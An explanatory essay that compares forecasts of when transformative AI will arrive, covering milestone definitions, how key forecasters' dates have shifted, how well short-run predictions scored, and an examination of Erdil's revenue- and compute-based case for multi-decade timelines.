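# Will transformative AI take decades or years? The forecasts, and the shocks that could slow it

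## What is being forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters call a prediction of when AI will reach a stated milestone a timeline, and they usually give it as a single year. Published years run from 2027 to well into the next century. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is moving, and partly because they are predicting different events. Nobody can date an industrial revolution to the year, so forecasters pick narrower events to stand in for one.

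Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on how to grade such predictions, compared three forecasts made in 2026. Two of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though each forecaster sets their own threshold. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 2028 for the automation of coding at AI companies. The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms an expert in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. The 2028 and 2050 forecasts can both be right because they concern different capabilities, but Benaich's can't be compared with either because he didn't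 define AGI.

### A ladder of milestones

The milestones in common use run roughly from easiest to hardest as follows.

1. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is the wording of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group treats the milestone as its headline. Its earlier work used a much stricter "superhuman coder", as productive as a company whose coders all matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and were 30 times as numerous. Dates for the two are not interchangeable.

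2. A superhuman AI researcher marks the point at which an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. What this adds to coding is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project uses this milestone too. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a near neighbour, 99 per cent automation of AI research and development, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

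3. All remote work becomes automatable when AI could do practically any job that a person now does entirely through a computer. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023), in *AI Timelines*, a written debate among three forecasters, set the bar at 99 per cent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years. The test is whether AI could replace the workers, and no employer need have done so.

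4. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its forecasting model, turns this into a thought experiment. Drop the system into the present day, give it the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and see whether it can fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must manage any tenth of them on half the country's AI computing power. On the bare count of jobs this is a slightly easier test than the 99 per cent one. It stands higher on the ladder because of the expert standard.

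5. AI does nearly all work at human cost or less. Physical jobs now count, so robots matter, and so does price. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI falls short of this on both points, since it leaves out physical work and allows a fivefold cost. A 2023 survey of AI academics came closer with questions about machines that outperform people at every task and about the automation of all occupations, and the medians, 2047 and 2116, lay almost seventy years apart.

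6. Economic growth reaches several times today's rate. This is a fact about the world's output, where the earlier milestones are mostly facts about what AI can do. Forecasters have no agreed threshold for it. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil used a physical proxy, the year in which humanity or its descendants consume 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. At 3 per cent growth a year a thousandfold rise takes about 234 years, and at 30 per cent a little over 26. Transformative AI in the full sense belongs on this rung, or close to it.

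The choice of milestone matters less if one expects AI to move quickly from one to the next. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about a year. When the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked why superhuman AI should come so soon, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied that the answer depends a bit on which milestone one means. On his view, the difference is small. Someone who expects robots, regulation or slow-moving firms to hold things up could agree with him about coding and still put the first and last milestones decades apart.

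### Medians and spreads

The year in a headline is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. It doesn't show how the other half of the probability is spread, which in AI forecasts can extend far beyond the median.

An invented forecast illustrates this. It counts from January 2027 and has a median wait of five years, which means even odds by January 2032. The uncertainty is proportional, with a one-in-four chance that the wait is more than 3.6 times the median and the same chance that it is less than the median divided by 3.6. (The waiting time follows a lognormal distribution.) Five years times 3.6 is 18 years, so the forecast gives a 25 per cent chance of a date after January 2045.

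| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Wait from January 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 months | mid-2027 |
| 25% | 1.4 years | spring 2028 |
| 50% | 5 years | January 2032 |
| 75% | 18 years | January 2045 |
| 90% | 57 years | about 2084 |

The average date under this curve, weighted by probability, is around 2057, 25 years after the median of 2032. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore quote different dates, one using the median and the other the average.

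A single forecast can span decades. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. His model had put the 90 per cent date at 2062, but he used his own judgement to move it later. Kokotajlo, whose dates are among the earliest in print, still gave a 6 per cent chance that AGI would not exist by 2050.

The forecast ranges are wide partly because they are sensitive to quantities that nobody knows precisely. METR found that changing a single setting in the AI Futures model could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That setting determines whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can handle comes more easily than the last. The rest of the uncertainty comes from doubt about whether the whole approach is right. In 2023, Erdil gave even odds that a model built on computing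 power captures most of what matters, and said that his dates become much later if it does not. Combining two such possibilities produces a distribution with an early peak and a long tail, and its median can fall in years that are not especially likely under either hypothesis.

The mode, the single most likely year, comes before the median in a distribution with a long tail of later years. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was working, and that the story stayed in 2027 partly because that was still his modal year. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, though many readers took the title as a best guess.

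### Inputs and effective compute

Most quantitative forecasts project the inputs to AI and then estimate how much of them transformative AI would require. The first input is money, which buys chips and electricity and pays researchers. The chips supply computing power, or compute, which companies divide among building models (training compute), testing research ideas (experiment compute) and running the finished models (inference compute). Researchers' labour and experiment compute together produce algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with less compute. Models also need data to learn from.

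Effective compute puts much of this into one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress:

E = C × S

Here C is the compute used in training and S is software efficiency, set at 1 for today's methods. If a company trains with four times as much compute next year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Its model should be about as good as one trained with twelve times as much compute using today's methods.

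S needs a theory of its own, because research drives it and research has inputs too. The AI Futures model uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

R is research effort, the product of research taste and the rate at which the company can run experiments. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, research effort must double every time software efficiency doubles just to keep progress at the same pace. Experiments need both coders and chips, and neither fully replaces the other. A company with unlimited automated coders would still have to wait for experiment compute, which is one reason the model can have a gap of years between automated coding and anything more dramatic. In this model, a shortage of money would slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

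The methods are most speculative when they estimate how much effective compute each rung requires. Cotra's 2020 report used the human brain as its reference point. The AI Futures Project first extrapolated METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, because it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder. Data fits the scheme least well. The 2025 version of the project's model assumed that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland lengthened his own forecast a little in case it doesn't.

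### Two senses of compressing decades into years

People speak of decades collapsing into years in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Forecasts also move later. The model that the same group released in December 2025 had pushed back its median for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because the group had corrected how it modelled AI's contribution to research.

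The other is a change in the world, in which AI does so much of the research that one year brings several years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, and growth at that rate is roughly two years of progress in one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case for the acceleration.

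A larger figure also circulates, but it measures researchers' labour rather than overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that a doubling of overall progress implies a labour uplift of perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. She calls the number very uncertain. Ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress because experiments still need chips and researchers find the easy ideas first. At a steady twofold pace, twenty years of progress at the old rate would still take ten. To fit decades of progress into two or three years, the pace would have to keep rising, and whether it will is a separate question from whether it has doubled.

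The two senses are connected. Suppose someone at the start of 2027 forecast a milestone for 2041 by extending the old rate of progress. If progress then runs at double speed, those fourteen years of progress take seven, and the date becomes 2034. The AI Futures forecasts already include AI's help with research, so halving the wait there would count the same effect twice.

### What the forecasters assume

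A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. An example is "an automated coder by 2030, provided that no war cuts off the supply of chips." If a war does cut off the supply and there is no automated coder by 2030, that doesn't make the forecast wrong. An all-things-considered forecast takes the chance of such a war into account when estimating the date.

Forecasters often don't specify which kind of forecast they are publishing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August 2026 that their supplementary material had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while in practice some of them had been assuming none. They settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates therefore deliberately exclude the effect of government restrictions, and a reader who wants to know when the milestone will actually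 arrive has to adjust for it.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 without a serious disruption, and a 10 per cent chance with one. If the forecaster puts the chance of such a disruption at 30 per cent, the all-things-considered chance of arrival by 2032 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38 per cent. The median arrival date therefore moves past 2032, even though the forecaster's view of the technology has not changed.

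Expert panels usually give all-things-considered dates, which explains some of the gap between their forecasts and the short timelines. But their forecasts can be conditional too. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel put the probability of that at 80 per cent, so the median without this condition would be later.

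Assumptions about disruption could account for the whole gap between forecasts only if the disruption is both likely and very long. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 if nothing intervenes. A disruption that ruled out the milestone before 2050 would need a probability of at least 44 per cent to bring the overall chance down to 50 per cent. A five-year delay would barely change the odds for that date.

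## How the forecasts have moved and how well they have done

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil debated when remote work would be automated. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years, or 2027, 2036 and 2063, and none of those dates has arrived. All three have since changed their forecasts. The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil has shrunk from 36 years to roughly 16, mostly because Erdil moved his date earlier.

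### Three forecasters, before and after the debate

In 2023, Kokotajlo and Cotra were already both forecasting AGI by estimating when somebody would have enough effective compute for it. In *AI Timelines*, the transcript of their debate, Kokotajlo put the requirement a few factors of ten lower than Cotra did, because he expected companies to do nearly all the training on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones. He also thought companies would probably reach it while they could still grow by simply buying more chips. Cotra guessed that this easy growth would run out first. Erdil forecast 40 years to Cotra's thirteen because he doubted such models, and he said he would land close to thirteen if he fully accepted one.

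*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) traces Kokotajlo's forecasts back to 2018. That year he gave a 30 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, from which the group infers a median of around 2070. By November 2020 his forecast was 2030, though for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. His AGI median dropped to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022 and stayed there for two years. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 that August and December 2030 by January 2026, although the January date was for top-expert-dominating AI. Several newspapers reported a retreat from 2027, but they compared the most likely year in the old scenario with a new median.

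In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast for top-expert-dominating AI by about a year and a half, which moved Kokotajlo's estimate to around mid-2029. One reason was data that led the group to think time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo changed his mind about what an automated coder would need to do. He had believed it would have to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time, but the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one-year tasks would be enough. The group's August update shortened the dates slightly, and another update followed in November. Every median Kokotajlo has given since November 2020 lies between 2027 and 2030.

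Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for when the computation to train a transformative model would become affordable. She used this as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, as she explained in the 2021 podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* on AXRP, though somebody would still have to build the model. Two years after the report, she moved her median to about 2040. Much of the change came from lowering the bar for what counts as transformative. She had come to think that AI able to do most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would soon produce AI that could do the rest of science. In February 2026 she told the podcast host Wiblin that she expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s, and things to move fast after that.

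Erdil's forecasts moved furthest. Before he studied AI closely, he might have guessed that it would take 200 years for the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year. On the remote-work question, he shortened his forecast from 40 years to about 30 because he had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. By April 2025 he had shortened it to about 20. He also forecasts when the economy will grow by more than 5 per cent a year for several consecutive years. His median for that was between 2055 and 2060, because he thinks AI's everyday competence lags well behind its mathematical ability.

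| | Earliest dated median | November 2023, 99% of remote jobs | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | about 2070 (2018, human-level machine intelligence; inferred) | 2027 | about mid-2029 (April 2026, top-expert-dominating AI) |
| Cotra | 2050 (2020, transformative model affordable) | 2036 | early 2030s (February 2026, automated AI research) |
| Erdil | 2063 (2023, 99% of remote jobs) | 2063 | about 2045 (April 2025, remote work) |

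Only the middle column compares answers to the same question, and that question has a flaw, raised in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, an essay on AI forecasting. People may keep some remote jobs for humans however capable AI becomes, because the law requires a responsible person or the client wants a human relationship. If those jobs make up more than 1 per cent of the total, a strict reader could say that the milestone was never reached.

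Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times as Kokotajlo. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charted the views of researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts under roughly similar definitions. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the rest of 2025, only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while others, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier again. According to Wiblin (2026), the 2025 swing began when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, led many people to shorten their timelines, but by the end of the year timelines were longer than before the swing.

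FutureSearch saw this as a problem, because forecasters who weigh evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Today's forecast should already include any change they can predict. The shared swings also suggest that these forecasters are reading the same few charts and each other's work, and that their agreement in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than fifteen independent opinions would be.

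### Surveys and panels

Larger groups give later dates. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences, ran the 2023 survey that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In its next survey the median was 2042. More than 1,000 researchers answered that survey in December 2024, before nearly all the progress that led other forecasters to revise their dates in 2026.

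The surveys are also known to be sensitive to how a question is framed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that the 2023 answers changed a great deal depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which that probability would reach a given level. The two forms should yield the same curve, so many respondents were probably coming up with a number on the spot.

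The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026, so its dates are more recent. Its superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047 for AGI, and the experts gave 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance that it doesn't at 20 per cent, so their answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

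Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, are much earlier. On 26 July 2026 it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Forecasters on each question predict when a single system will pass a particular set of tests. The date for weakly general AI had moved later since 2025, even though AI was improving quickly. Some of that shift may reflect how the question is set up, since even a capable model doesn't settle it until somebody shows that it passes every test.

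Part of the gap between the forecasts from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI. Who takes part probably matters too, because people who volunteer forecasts about AI are likely to expect a lot of it.

### Scoring the short-run forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had been on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel since August 2025, so he could also score his own answers.

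| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
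| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly percentage scores grow on a steady exponential trend. In the time a benchmark score takes to go from 2 to 4 per cent, it would also go from 10 to 20, but he had expected it to go from 10 to about 12.

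The worst miss may be in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians may need years to validate the solution, but if it is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

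The Forecasting Research Institute similarly concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. That conclusion carries some weight because a forecasting body has little to gain from saying this.

Forecasters did much better in calendar year 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were also fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but on simple computer tasks they forecast 60 per cent and AI reached 72.6. Their worst miss was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test. Cotra found that her own 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion, though the starting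 figure in the survey may have been too low.

Her forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that she thought the true figure would pass 100 hours by December and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check. So forecasters who follow AI closely were about right in 2025 but expected too little progress in 2026, which is weaker evidence of a consistent bias than Todd's eighteen months suggest when treated as a single period.

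According to Todd, what company leaders promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen months. That is a decent record over short periods, but at the slow end of that range, a five-year promise would take fifteen years. One of the longer promises, Anthropic's prediction of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of it coming true at around 6 per cent.

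### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo has a longer record with scenarios than with dates. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* got most things right, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author later worked with him. Two of its errors were predicting events too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than the essay predicted. The essay was less accurate about how people would use the technology than about the technology itself, and the flood of AI propaganda it predicted never came.

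*AI 2027* has graded its own scenario by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the story. It put the real pace at about two-thirds of the scenario's in February 2026, as Observer (2026) reported, at roughly 65 per cent in April, and at 70 to 90 per cent in August. At 65 per cent, something the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would take 37 months and arrive around May 2028. At 80 per cent, the middle of the August range, it would take 30 months and arrive in October 2027.

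In the 2023 debate, Erdil complained that Kokotajlo left almost no room for delays. Kokotajlo replied that nobody adjusts a trend extrapolation for the planning fallacy. So far, events have run behind Kokotajlo's scenario, as Erdil would have guessed, but only by months. The scenario also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd points out that it had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

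The authors graded their own predictions, and had to decide which ones to count and how to date them. The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario. Its most disputed claim is that superintelligence arrives one year after automated coding, and nothing that happens before automated coding can test that.

### How far the record reaches

Todd's misses are less independent than they look, because scores in mathematics and coding, time horizons and revenue all rise when models get better faster. A forecaster who underestimated that one trend would have underestimated all of them. Forecasters have also erred in different directions on different kinds of question. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic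 indicators. In 2023 both Cotra and Kokotajlo admitted that useful products had come more slowly than they had expected. Revenue has since grown faster than forecast, but GDP has not. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Tests over longer periods are rare, and their results are mixed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI in 2010. He was wrong, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and got the late 2020s, which looks far more plausible now than it did then. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 experts forecast dates for 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. These cases show that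 a long forecast can fail in either direction, but there are too few of them to show which is more common.

The experts' median forecast of 2050 implied a wait of 24 years. If AI is moving twice as fast as they assumed, the wait becomes 12 years and the date 2038. A timeline as short as 2030 would require AI to move six times as fast as they assumed. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was wrong by nearly that much. He expected a score of 97 per cent in 2030, and AI had reached 94 per cent about a year after he joined the panel. Most of the other misses were a matter of months. An error that large would also have to hold for all the work that benchmarks don't measure, and the panel's forecasts of that work have hardly been tested.

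Researchers are trying to measure whether a good forecasting record carries over to a different kind of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on unusual questions, beginning with conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the odds of a stock market crash. Forecasts of AI progress after a crash or a war are also conditional, and nobody has a scored record on them.

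## The case that the capability is decades away

Erdil had the latest date of the three forecasters in the 2023 debate. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave his reasons for a revised median of about 20 years for the automation of remote work, with a 30 per cent chance that it would take ten years or less. He wrote this in April 2025 as a researcher at Epoch AI. He expects AI to automate the whole economy and cause explosive growth, but disagrees with people who expect that in a few years.

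### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

Erdil bases his forecast on the trend in revenue, because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extending the trend in workers' share of American income would give a date a century or more away. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells to big technology companies as well as AI labs.

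Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46 per cent of American wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. He lowered it to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer remote jobs.

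NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $35.1 billion for the quarter to October 2024, or about $140 billion a year. Annual revenue would have to double a little over seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil calculated that this would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but he thought that unrealistic. Since early 2023 growth had looked more like a straight line, with about $20 billion of annualised revenue added each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He considered that too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

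Erdil says that the 30 per cent isn't essential, and that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a wait of decades. The arithmetic doesn't bear him out. Suppose that seven doublings remain and the first takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| none | 7 years |
| 10% | about 10 years |
| 20% | about 15 years |
| 30% | about 26 years |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 years |

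A mild slowdown adds only three years. The wait lasts decades only if the slowdown is fairly sharp and starts soon.

### What revenue did next

The straight line matched Nvidia's revenue closely for about a year. It implied about $55 billion for the quarter to October 2025, and Nvidia reported $57.0 billion. Revenue then grew faster than the line, reaching $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. For the quarter to October 2026, the line implied about $75 billion, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports $115.8 billion. Annual growth rose from 62 per cent in the quarter to October 2025 to 103 per cent a year later. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

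Over the full two years, Nvidia's revenue doubled about every 14 months, close to the unslowed pace that Erdil thought unrealistic. July's figure was 5.7 doublings short of $20 trillion, and October's was 5.4 short. At the two-year pace, revenue would cross that threshold in early 2033. If Erdil's 30 per cent slowdown started now instead, and the next doubling took a year, it would cross around 2040. The same rule applied in early 2025 gave 2051, so less than two years of strong growth has brought the date forward by about a decade. Any method that assumes the slowdown begins on the day of the forecast has this weakness.

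Growth in spending on AI chips must slow at some point unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster. Five more doublings would take Nvidia's sales to about an eighth of today's world output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts world spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year partly because it started with a small share of the world's AI chips. Once the leading labs use most of those chips, keeping up that pace would require world spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

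A commenter on Sharmake's Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's essay raised a different objection to the choice of Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue measures investment in AI, and companies could spend a great deal on chips without automating anything. What customers pay for AI is a better guide, and it has grown faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026. That revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If it then tripled every year, it would pass $20 trillion in just under five years.

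You and Bye don't treat that kind of extrapolation as a forecast. They think coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, may have caused a single spurt. After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's revenue similarly rose more than tenfold in a year, and then growth settled at about threefold. Growth may already have slowed slightly within 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again, but the figures are too rough to be sure.

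The $20 trillion threshold is also less certain than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that AI companies would collect what the workers now earn. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of the current price, those companies would collect $2 trillion, only about two doublings above Nvidia's current revenue. Prices could also stay high while AI did only part of the work. Revenue is evidence that AI is becoming more useful, but not of which jobs it still can't do.

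### Counting brains

Erdil's second route to 20 years goes through computing power. AI needs more examples than a person does to learn the same thing, so he assumes that the first systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing as the brains of the people they replace. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. If chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. He supposes that the world then spends $10 trillion a year on computing:

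3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 10¹³ dollars a year = 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year

There are about 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so this comes to 10²⁶ FLOP per second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which makes about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. The machines would have about ten times humanity's computing power, which Erdil takes as a reasonable default for the point when AI's work becomes more economically important than ours.

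Two of his choices make the date later. The tenfold surplus alone adds almost nine years if chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates they have. He also counts every brain on Earth, although only remote workers need replacing. If one person in ten worked remotely, the supply in 2045 would be a hundred times the combined capacity of their brains.

The supply of chips has also grown quickly. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so by this yardstick one H100 equals one brain. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. If it kept tripling, it would match eight billion brains in 2031. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* gives a reason to doubt that it will keep tripling. Each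 year, better chips multiply computing power by 1.4, new factories multiply it by 1.2, and shifting production capacity from other devices to AI multiplies it by 1.8. By the end of 2027, there will be little capacity left to shift. Growth would then fall to about 1.7 times a year, and the stock would match eight billion brains around 2035.

A digital worker may not need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* found that this rate implied about 100,000 workers on OpenAI's computing power, some 500 times fewer than its own estimate, which assumes work that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a later Epoch estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on leading models at the same time. Agents don't sleep, so they could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people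 working 40 hours a week. If an hour of an agent's time were as good as an hour of a person's, computing power would hardly hold back the automation of remote work, so the argument depends on what the agents can do.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil argued against expecting AI workers to be far more productive than human ones. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, roughly the world's output per person. That revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously. He saw no reason for it to rise much before AI had automated most of the economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

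The table compares You and Bye's revenue figures with Epoch AI's chip counts. The 2026 chip counts are rough because they are extrapolated from the 2025 counts, assuming fourfold annual growth for Anthropic and threefold for the world.

| | Annualised revenue | H100-equivalents | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $5.5bn | 400,000 | $14,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21bn | 1.7 million | $12,000 |
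| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9bn | probably over 1 million | under $9,000 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $65bn | perhaps 2.2 million | about $29,000 |
| All generative AI, June 2026 | $175bn | perhaps 28 million | about $6,000 |

Erdil's claim held through 2025 and still holds on his own worldwide measure, but it has failed at Anthropic, where revenue per chip seems to have roughly tripled in seven months. The worldwide figure is a poor guide to the best models because many of the chips do other jobs, such as choosing which advertisements people see. Anthropic's figure is also imperfect, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share.

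The Dwarkesh Podcast essay attributes the change to higher profit margins, more expensive computing and a larger share of chips being used to serve customers instead of training new models. Chip rental prices had risen by more than 40 per cent since February. This suggests that Erdil read too much into the flat figure. When AI companies compete on price, their revenue per chip stays close to the cost of renting it, however capable the model is.

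An estimate in the same essay supports his view. If an H100 could run an AI equal to a human software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times what it rents for even in a shortage. Either AI is still well short of a full engineer, or customers haven't yet realised what it can do.

### Moravec's paradox

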